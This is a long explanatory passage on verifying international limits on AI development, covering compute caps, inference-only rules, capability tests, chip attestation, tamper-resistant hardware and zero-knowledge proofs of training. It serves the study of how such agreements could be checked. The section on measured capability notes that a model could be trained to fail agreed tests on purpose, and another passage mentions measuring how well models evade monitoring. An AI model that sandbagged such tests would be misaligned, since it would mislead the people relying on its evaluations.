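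In Dean and Larsen's example, when the company slows down, the share of its compute used for work that improves capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The hard part is deciding what counts as improving capabilities, because a better test for dangerous behaviour might also help a company train a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research uncounted. This suits the rival, but some of a compliant project's safety work will count against its allowance.

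Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe perhaps 30 projects that it counts as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute is really capabilities work, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers some of it. A reviewer would still have to recognize the capabilities work from a description the company wrote.

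Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around it. Two of their main concerns are work done on outside compute and capabilities research done under another label, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. They estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure, but no one has measured the error rate of such an audit, and they say they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

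If an error of 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. In a fleet of a million chips like those in the earlier example, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. A disclosure this accurate could show that a company had moved most of its compute away from research, but it could not rule out one large forbidden run.

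The public figures would reveal fairly little, and companies may not mind publishing them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But the auditor would see a log of code, datasets and experiments that describes the whole research programme. No project would show that log to a rival, so the rival has to trust someone else's auditor or find a way to check the log without reading it.

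### Inference on permitted models

A project could instead promise that certain chips will run only models from an agreed list. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that this could support a pause on training, whereas checking that training stays within a limit is arguably harder but lets some training continue. The list can identify each model by a hash of its weights, so the verifier never needs the weights themselves. Later sections describe how a verifier could check that a chip's outputs came from a listed model.

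The claim does not have to cover every chip. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips and proves that 80,000 of them did nothing but permitted inference. If the verifier knows about all the chips, only the other 20,000 could have trained anything, and at 40% utilisation they would need 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The project has then shown that it stayed under the limit for the first 145 days without disclosing any of its training records.

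But inference can also contribute to training. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to make many attempts at a task. Generating the attempts is inference, so a project could do that on the restricted chips and adjust the weights elsewhere. A permitted model could also carry out AI research by writing code and planning experiments.

Some proposals therefore restrict which models may do research. Under a *deployment lag*, a company may use only models that are at least, say, six months old for its AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, judges a cap on research compute to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and using both to be ideal. A lag is awkward to verify because, as Lifland notes, auditors would have to tell internal use from customers' use and make sure that the company was not doing its research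 with a model it had released to the public, or with another company's model.

Because such checks are still immature, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would allow the data centres to turn back on.

### Measured capability

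A limit on capability is hard to check, although it seems the most direct way to address a rival's worry about what AI can do. A project wants its models to score below the limit, and failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one. The project could train a model to do badly on the agreed questions, or test a weaker model instead. Testing also can't reveal that a model exceeds the limit until that model already exists.

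Testing is difficult even when everyone involved is honest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had a related problem when it assessed research at Anthropic. It had unusual access, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

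OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

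This omission can be large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. That might measure the danger better, but the project would have to reveal more.

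### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Compute is easier to check than capability, but a compute threshold is useful only if compute remains a fair guide to danger. Kaplan's article gives reason to doubt that it will. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a rival with a threshold of 10^26 would not have objected to them. Nesov points out that the strongest models may still have exceeded that threshold, because the statement in the article covers only most of the models.

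Training methods also keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. If that rate continues, a limit of 10^26 FLOP will weaken quickly. The estimate uses a method, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that places tests and models on one scale even if the models were not all evaluated on the same tests.

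| Years after the parties set the limit | Compute that the best permitted model would have needed at the start | Limit that would hold capability constant | Chips needed to match the original 10^26 model in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 90 |

After a year, a project could obey the limit and still build a model that would have required six times the limit when the parties signed. Its proof would be valid, but it would not reassure a rival that had kept up with the research. The last column shows a more serious problem for the verifier, because a cluster of 560 chips is much easier to hide than one of 20,000. A reply to backslashN's post also concludes that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

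The case for keeping compute limits is that a rival threatening sabotage under MAIM mainly fears superintelligence, and whoever builds that first will probably use a great deal of compute. Better methods help large projects as well as small ones, so a limit can still hold back the frontier even as the models below it improve. However, a limit on large training runs does little about the models that *Small models, big threats* (2026) discusses, which need little compute and could still be dangerous, for example by helping with biological attacks or cyberattacks.

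The sixfold rate may also overstate what small projects gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. In its made-up example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A project confined to smaller runs would gain less from such methods and might find them harder to discover.

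There are practical reasons too. The United Nations brief points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. None of the other claims is as easy to check while revealing so little.

A limit would last longer if the parties also restricted research. Suppose they set the limit at a tenth of the compute they think is dangerous. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, that margin is gone in about 15 months. If a cap on research compute slowed this progress to twofold a year, the margin would last more than three years. Lifland similarly argues that when rules only delay large training runs, improved methods accumulate in the meantime and capability jumps once the runs go ahead.

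The parties could also lower the limit on a schedule, by about 14% a month at the sixfold rate. This would hold the capability allowed under the limit roughly constant, but the rules would apply to more and more projects. After two years the limit would be 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 17-day run on 10,000 chips in the first section would be more than twice that size. Many developers who had never been near the frontier would then need a cheap way to prove what their chips had been doing.

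## Hardware attestation

The chips could provide some of this proof cheaply. In an *attestation*, a chip signs a statement about which hardware and software it is running, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. Chip makers already sell this feature to cloud customers who do not want to trust the data centre's operator. A project could use it to show a rival that it is complying, but the party under suspicion would then own the chips.

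### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation depends on a *root of trust*, a small part of the chip that the maker fixes at manufacture and on which every later check relies. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, it consists of secret keys fused into the silicon, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In simplified form, an attestation then has five steps:

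1. In the factory, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, its built-in code checks the maker's signature on the first piece of software and hashes that software before running it. Each piece then hashes the next one. Engineers call this *measured boot*.
3. The verifier sends a *challenge*, a long random number that it has never used before.
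4. The chip combines the challenge and the hashes in a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's public key, and the hashes against a list of software it has approved.

The chip keeps one running value, m, instead of storing every hash. For each new piece of software with hash h, it replaces m with the hash of m and h together. The final value therefore depends on every piece and on the order in which they ran. Software that loads late can add to this record but cannot remove anything from it. Without the challenge, a project could save an accurate report in January and send it again in June.

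A report might contain these entries, with invented values:

| Entry | Sample value | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Chip 48,213, with its certificate | The maker issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it |
| Start-up software | Hash beginning 9c41 | It matches the maker's current release |
| Program | Hash beginning e07b | It matches a program that both sides approved |
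| Settings | Memory protection on, debugging off | The project cannot use ordinary tools to alter the program as it runs |
| Challenge | Number beginning 5d2f | It matches the number sent two seconds ago |
| Signature | Made with the secret key of chip 48,213 | It is valid for all the entries above |

The attestation shows that chip 48,213 is genuine and was running program e07b a moment ago. The verifier still does not know what the program is for, unless someone it trusts has read the code. Even reading the code may not reveal the size of the run, because an ordinary training program takes the model's size, the data and the length of the run from separate files. The program's hash would be the same for a run of 10^22 FLOP and for one of 10^26.

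One remedy is to also sign all the code and data that the project loads after start-up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design from the company EQTY Lab that does this with a temporary key. An auditor with the full logs can match them to the signatures. This would make a training transcript much harder to fake, but the auditor would read everything in it.

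Each report also covers only one chip, so a project could send perfect reports from most of its chips and do the forbidden training on the rest. The verifier needs a complete list of chips from another source, because the system has no record of a chip that never sends a report.

### Confidential computing

Chip makers usually sell attestation as part of *confidential computing*, which protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a closed-off part of the processor that the owner's software cannot read. A hospital could rent a chip from a cloud company and check its attestation report before sending patients' records.

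*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use the same arrangement to test a model's capabilities. The environment would run only code that both sides had approved. The verifier would not see the weights, and the project would not see the test.

Intel and AMD build such environments into their main processors, and Nvidia built one into the H100. But a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together under this protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs that used several AI chips, and that the company had suggested its next generation would. Ansari repeated this limitation a year later but relied on the 2025 paper, so newer chips may have overcome it. Until whole clusters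 have this protection, Ansari thinks it suits small tasks on one chip better than frontier training.

Data must stay encrypted whenever it leaves the protected area, and encrypting it takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much for an H100, assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. Encrypting traffic on the fast links between neighbouring chips, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity. The slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and encrypting all traffic with the chip's own memory about 11%. The 145-day run in the earlier example would take four or five days longer at 3%, and about 18 days longer at 11%. These figures are calculated from specifications, not measured. Dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead, while the H100's existing encryption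 also adds some delay.

### Adding up signed counts

To support a threshold claim, each chip would sign a count of the work it had done, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs. A program approved by both sides would add up the counts and reveal only whether the claim was true. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a certificate that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train, without the exact figure.

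Adding up the chips' operations is difficult because chips in a training run constantly pass results to one another, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends a result back. If every message carried a single running total, B's reply would be marked 3,000. Chip A would add that to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations between them.

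Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip whose work could have affected the data. When a message arrives with the sender's list, the receiver compares the two lists and keeps the larger figure for each chip:

new entry for chip s = max(own entry for s, received entry for s)

The compute behind a piece of data is the sum of the entries. In the example, A's list has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips already exchange.

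The finished weights can leave the cluster with a signed copy of the list. A later run that starts from those weights inherits their total, so splitting a large run into smaller ones no longer helps someone cheat.

A project might still discard the list and bring the old weights back disguised as new training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would use the hashes of inputs and admit outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or its hash had been on record for some months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. The rule would also place some burden on compliant projects, which would have to wait to use their newest data or submit it to an auditor.

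A project could still pass if a few thousand of its chips were broken or disconnected and sent no reports. If reports cover the work of 97,000 out of 100,000 chips, the other 3,000 would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, even at full utilisation.

Claims about the type of work are much harder to check automatically. One approach is for the project to declare every operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce roughly 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips, so the devices would have to share the analysis. Another approach is to infer the type of work from power use, memory and network traffic, but this will sometimes flag innocent work. A project could then have to reveal a secret experiment to prove that it complied. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might instead construct a different, harmless job that triggers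 the same false alarm.

### A second processor in a sealed box

Current chips could not keep such a count reliable if a project were determined to cheat. The H100 has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and they are vulnerable to tampering through firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for counting but also the weakest against an adversary.

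*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG) would provide better protection. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of the idea, published in 2025. The design has two main components, a *guarantee processor* and a *secure enclosure*.

The guarantee processor is a small separate chip. In the strongest version, it sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it can count, encrypt and sign them without relying on the AI chip's own attestation features. It could also check results by repeating a small random sample of the calculations. Because the processor is simple and has little to do with the AI chip's performance, its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor in existing servers, since these cards already handle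 traffic between machines, and companies other than the AI chip's maker can make them.

The enclosure surrounds both chips. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one has sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, and erases the secret key if anything disturbs them. The chip can then no longer sign reports, so the verifier investigates why the reports have stopped. The enclosure could also destroy the chip.

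Sealing AI chips is awkward because they run hot and break down. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure's wall without creating a way in for tools. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure around eight chips has a 34% chance of containing a failure within the year, and one around 72 chips has a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure for repairs.

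Petrie and colleagues list several international uses. A state could prove how much compute went into a model, or that no run above a limit had taken place on a given set of devices. It could prove the result of a capability test without handing over the model. States could also restrict a powerful model to approved devices, or require the consent of several governments for large training runs.

A project that fears sabotage should worry about some versions of flexHEG, in which the guarantee processor stops the AI chip unless it receives an approved update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If Washington and Beijing must both approve each update, either can shut down the other's cluster by withholding approval. Petrie and colleagues would separate the self-destruct mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but this does not prevent a shutdown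 caused by a withheld update. A project that wants only to prove what its chips have done can leave out the ability to stop them. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for that purpose.

### When the owner is the suspect

Chip makers designed confidential computing for clouds, where the main threats are hackers and other customers. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari reports that the industry generally treats such attacks as out of scope. But in an inspection, the potential attacker owns the building, has years to work in private and may have a government's help. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial attestation.

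Attestation may be useful even if some projects can forge its reports. In the sabotage model's earlier example, an inspection had to catch at least 42% of offenders for a passing result to deter an attack. If attestation catches every offender that cannot forge reports, a rival can believe that up to 58% of offenders can forge them and still not attack a project that passes. But projects with the resources to build dangerous AI are probably also better able to forge reports, so a rival should expect a higher share of forgers among the projects it fears most.

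Cheating is also harder when there are many chips. Ansari points out that a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. If the verifier has a list of every chip and each has its own key, a stolen key can disguise only one chip. Ansari therefore thinks the right standard is the one nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence, even if it isn't impossible.

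This argument is stronger for enforcing a compute limit than for protecting secrets. Hiding a large training run would require compromising a great many devices, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that one compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

It is uncertain how much better an enclosure would be. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices held the highest American rating for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. But none of the four had to cool an AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. They find the cost per device hard to estimate.

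### Who made the chip

Relying on a large number of chips offers no protection if the chip maker helps a project cheat. Whoever controls the maker's signing key can certify as many fake chips as the project needs, and a hidden design flaw is present in every copy. Ansari considers supply-chain interference a more serious threat from states than attacks on single chips.

The two sides have different reasons to distrust the same chip:

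| | American project | Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designed in the United States | The Chinese verifier fears that the maker helped forge the reports | The project fears hidden access or a secret off-switch |
| Chip designed in China | The project fears hidden access or a secret off-switch | The American verifier fears that the maker helped forge the reports |

Aarne and Petrie mention a precedent for such fears, the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect physical defences to be harder to check than encryption, because the science behind them is less settled.

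The easiest remedy is to publish the design so that both sides can look for flaws, though they may miss a subtle one. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design would be safer, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other and an odd choice would stand out. But a published design doesn't guarantee that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore station representatives of each bloc at the factories, have someone other than the manufacturer test the guarantee processors, and distribute the finished devices at random so that a cheat could not buy up a doctored batch.

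Inspectors would examine a random sample of devices in detail, including by imaging their circuits. If they examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a doctored batch of 1,000. For a batch of 5,000, the chance is over 99%. As with racks and snapshots, a small sample is usually enough to catch a cheat because a large run needs so many devices. The verifier must also be able to recognise a doctored device.

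Rivals that cannot agree on a design could each supply a guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A false report would then need the help of both blocs, so other countries could trust the result as long as they did not suspect the two of colluding. Both blocs would also need to secure the enclosure, perhaps by putting one bloc's box inside the other's. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

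Using two processors makes lying harder, but either bloc could lock a device by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk. A device with three processors could follow the majority, but the rivals would have to find a third maker they both trusted. A project that fears sabotage might prefer that a mismatch lead to an inspection while the chips keep running.

### Location checks and American law

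A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

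Checking a chip's location this way suits a project that wants to protect its sites, because it reveals only a rough location. It would help a verifier confirm that declared chips had not left the country for a secret cluster. But Scher and Thiergart stress that the check depends on the chip's private key staying secret, since anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

US lawmakers want location checks for a different reason. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. Commerce could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman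 objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, the owner can move the evidence first.

The industry has given mixed answers on whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

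The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The final text was not yet public.

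The law would do little to reassure Beijing about American projects. It concerns where chips are, not what they compute, and the committee's version covers only chips abroad. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tracking that only Washington controls may make Chinese buyers more suspicious of American chips, and a ban on the best American chips would push Chinese projects towards domestic ones. Any later agreement would then have to cover two families of hardware with different makers and roots of trust.

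### How soon the tools could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means only engineering remains. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Currently deployable |
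| Location checks by response time, in software | Near-term |
| Attestation that builds on commercial products | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proofs from flexHEG devices | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' approval | Speculative |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar timeline of about four to eight years for hardware built into new chips, mostly because older chips stay useful for so long.

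Adding devices to existing servers would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. An early prototype measures a chip's power use, but it is still far from counting the chip's operations inside a sealed box. In the meantime, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the attestation already in chips, supported by tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for signs of cheating.

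## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A rival that distrusts a chip's maker has little reason to believe what the chip signs. But the rival can check a cryptographic proof on its own computer, without trusting the project's hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* also reveals nothing except that a statement is true, which would suit a project with secrets well if such proofs took less computation. Researchers have produced proofs for training steps on small networks, and in November 2026 Anthropic released a tool that proves which large model gave an answer, but nobody has yet produced a proof for a frontier training run.

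### What a proof has to guarantee

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the necessary properties roughly as follows:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the project follows the procedure, an honest verifier accepts the proof.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating project has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

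Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if someone who knows none of the secrets could make up messages that look just like the real ones, because the real messages then cannot reveal the secrets. The warhead test with preloaded bubbles uses the same idea, since inspectors could have written down the expected count in advance.

A practical proof should also be *succinct*, meaning short and much quicker to check than the original computation was to run. The rival depends on soundness, while a compliant project depends on zero knowledge and also on completeness, since wrongly failing the check could lead to an attack.

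### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product, C, combines a row of A with a column of B. The bottom-right entry uses the second row of A and the second column of B, which gives 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The rows of C are (19, 22) and (43, 50).

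A verifier can check C without multiplying A by B. It picks a random vector r and compares C·r with A·(B·r). If r is (1, 2), the calculation is:

- B·r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A·(B·r) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- C·r = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the project had claimed 51 instead of 50, C·r would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. This error would pass the check only if the second entry of r were zero. If the verifier draws each entry at random from the whole numbers 0 to 100, the chance of that is 1 in 101.

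Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Any wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/p. To see why, take a wrong entry in C and suppose the verifier has drawn every entry of r except the one that multiplies it. Only one of the p possible values for that last entry can make the row pass the check. If p is near 2^61, a wrong C has at most about a 1 in 2 × 10^18 chance of passing.

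The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications, while the check takes 3 × 10^8.

The project must fix C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of C to (45, 49), and the check would still give 45 + 98 = 143.

### Hiding the matrices

In this check the verifier reads all three matrices, which in a real training run would contain the project's weights and data. To keep them hidden, cryptographers combine commitments with the *sum-check protocol*, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point.

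Take the claim that 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The project draws a straight line through the two numbers from A, a(x) = 3 + x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. The line for the numbers from B is b(x) = 6 + 2x. The project multiplies the two lines to get q(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x², which it sends to the verifier.

The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. It then picks a random value of x, say 5, and finds that q(5) = 128. This should equal a(5) × b(5), which is 8 × 16 = 128.

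A project that claimed 51 would have to send a different formula, such as 18 + 13x + 2x², which gives 133 at x = 5. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so the project's chance of escaping detection is at most 2/p. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. To test a whole matrix product this way, the verifier first combines all the product's entries into one sum, using random weights.

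The verifier still needs a(5) and b(5), which depend on the secret matrices. The project therefore commits to the matrices at the start using a *polynomial commitment*, which lets it later prove the hidden formula's value at one point without revealing the rest of the formula.

Messages such as 18 + 12x + 2x² also reveal a good deal about the numbers used to compute them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) points out that sum-check is zero-knowledge only if commitments protect the formulas. Some commitments allow arithmetic on hidden values, so the verifier can combine a commitment to 18 with a commitment to 32 and confirm that the result is a commitment to 50.

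The *Fiat–Shamir* method lets the project produce a proof without being in contact with the verifier. The project hashes its messages so far and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choice. It cannot predict the hash, so it cannot tailor its messages to it. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

### From one step to a whole run

For example, in one training step, a model with a single weight of 2 receives the input 3 and predicts 6, but the right answer is 7. The error is −1, and the gradient, which measures how the error depends on the weight, is −1 × 3 = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3.

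To prove this step, the project commits to the old weight, the input, the answer and the new weight, then proves that the four calculations are consistent with each other. A real step has billions of weights but the same structure. For each matrix product in the prediction, the software computes two more to calculate the gradients. For functions that are awkward to express with addition and multiplication, the project proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

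A training run may have 100,000 steps, and a rival does not want to check a separate proof for each. Kaizen, a 2024 system, avoids this by *recursion*. Each proof after the first shows that the project did that step correctly and that a valid proof exists for the previous step. The rival therefore checks only the last proof, which is no longer than the first.

### The statement a project would prove

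For a compute threshold, the project would publish commitments to its training code, its data, its starting weights and its final weights. It would then prove that it knows secret files for which all of the following are true:

1. The files match the published commitments.
2. The starting weights came from a public random-number generator.
3. Running the code on the data, from the starting weights, produces the final weights.
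4. The total compute of all the steps is no more than 10^26 FLOP.

The proof can enforce the limit with a running total, F_t = F_(t−1) + f_t, where f_t is the FLOP used in step t. Every step's proof includes the condition that F_t is at most 10^26. The second condition stops the project from starting with weights it had already trained elsewhere.

A valid proof of this statement does not rule out another training run on undeclared compute. The training data could also include outputs from a stronger secret model, so the agreement still needs a rule about where data comes from.

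The files stay hidden, but other information can still leak. If the project publishes a commitment after every step, a rival can time the steps and see when the run stalls. The size of a proof may indicate the size of the model. The limit also reveals something, and "under 3.1 × 10^25" reveals more than "under 10^26". Publishing on a fixed schedule, padding proofs to a standard length and using round limits would all reduce these leaks.

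Many earlier systems also require the verifier to know the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers (Cong, Chow et al., 2025). Anthropic considers its architecture too sensitive to show even to METR's embedded staff. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping a model's architecture in a private file and publishing only the file's hash. They expect that a rival could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, but not the design.

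### What researchers have measured

The early results were for very simple models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes 2023 work by Policharla, Sanjam Garg and five others on logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Proving a training run on 4 gigabytes of data took about 4,000 times as much computation as the run itself. *zkDL* (2023) applied sum-check to operations from several training steps at once, so that many processors could work on the proof in parallel.

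*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which extended full proofs of training to a neural network with 10 million weights. Kaizen took a reported 22 minutes to prove each training step on a batch of 16 examples. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) cut this to 70 seconds for a slightly larger network of a different kind, which processes text one character at a time. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) handled training that several parties share without pooling their data, and relied only on well-understood cryptographic assumptions.

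| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | A training run | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after an hour of commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Every step so far | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| SUMMER, 2025 | Every step so far | 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step | 165 KB | 0.02 seconds |
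| Falafel, 2026 | Shared training | LeNet, a small image classifier | 150 seconds per round | 70 KB | – |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | A finished model's test result | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MB | 0.4 seconds |

The figures in the first row come from a smaller test that Liang and colleagues ran on their own hardware. The systems also ran on different machines, so the table is a better guide to the general trend than to how the systems rank.

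Proofs already take little computation to check and are small enough to email, or nearly so. The difficulty is how long they take to generate. At SUMMER's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take 81 days for a network with 12 million weights, and a model with 100 billion weights is more than 8,000 times larger.

In the literature, researchers have handled larger models only by proving something narrower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. That form of fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

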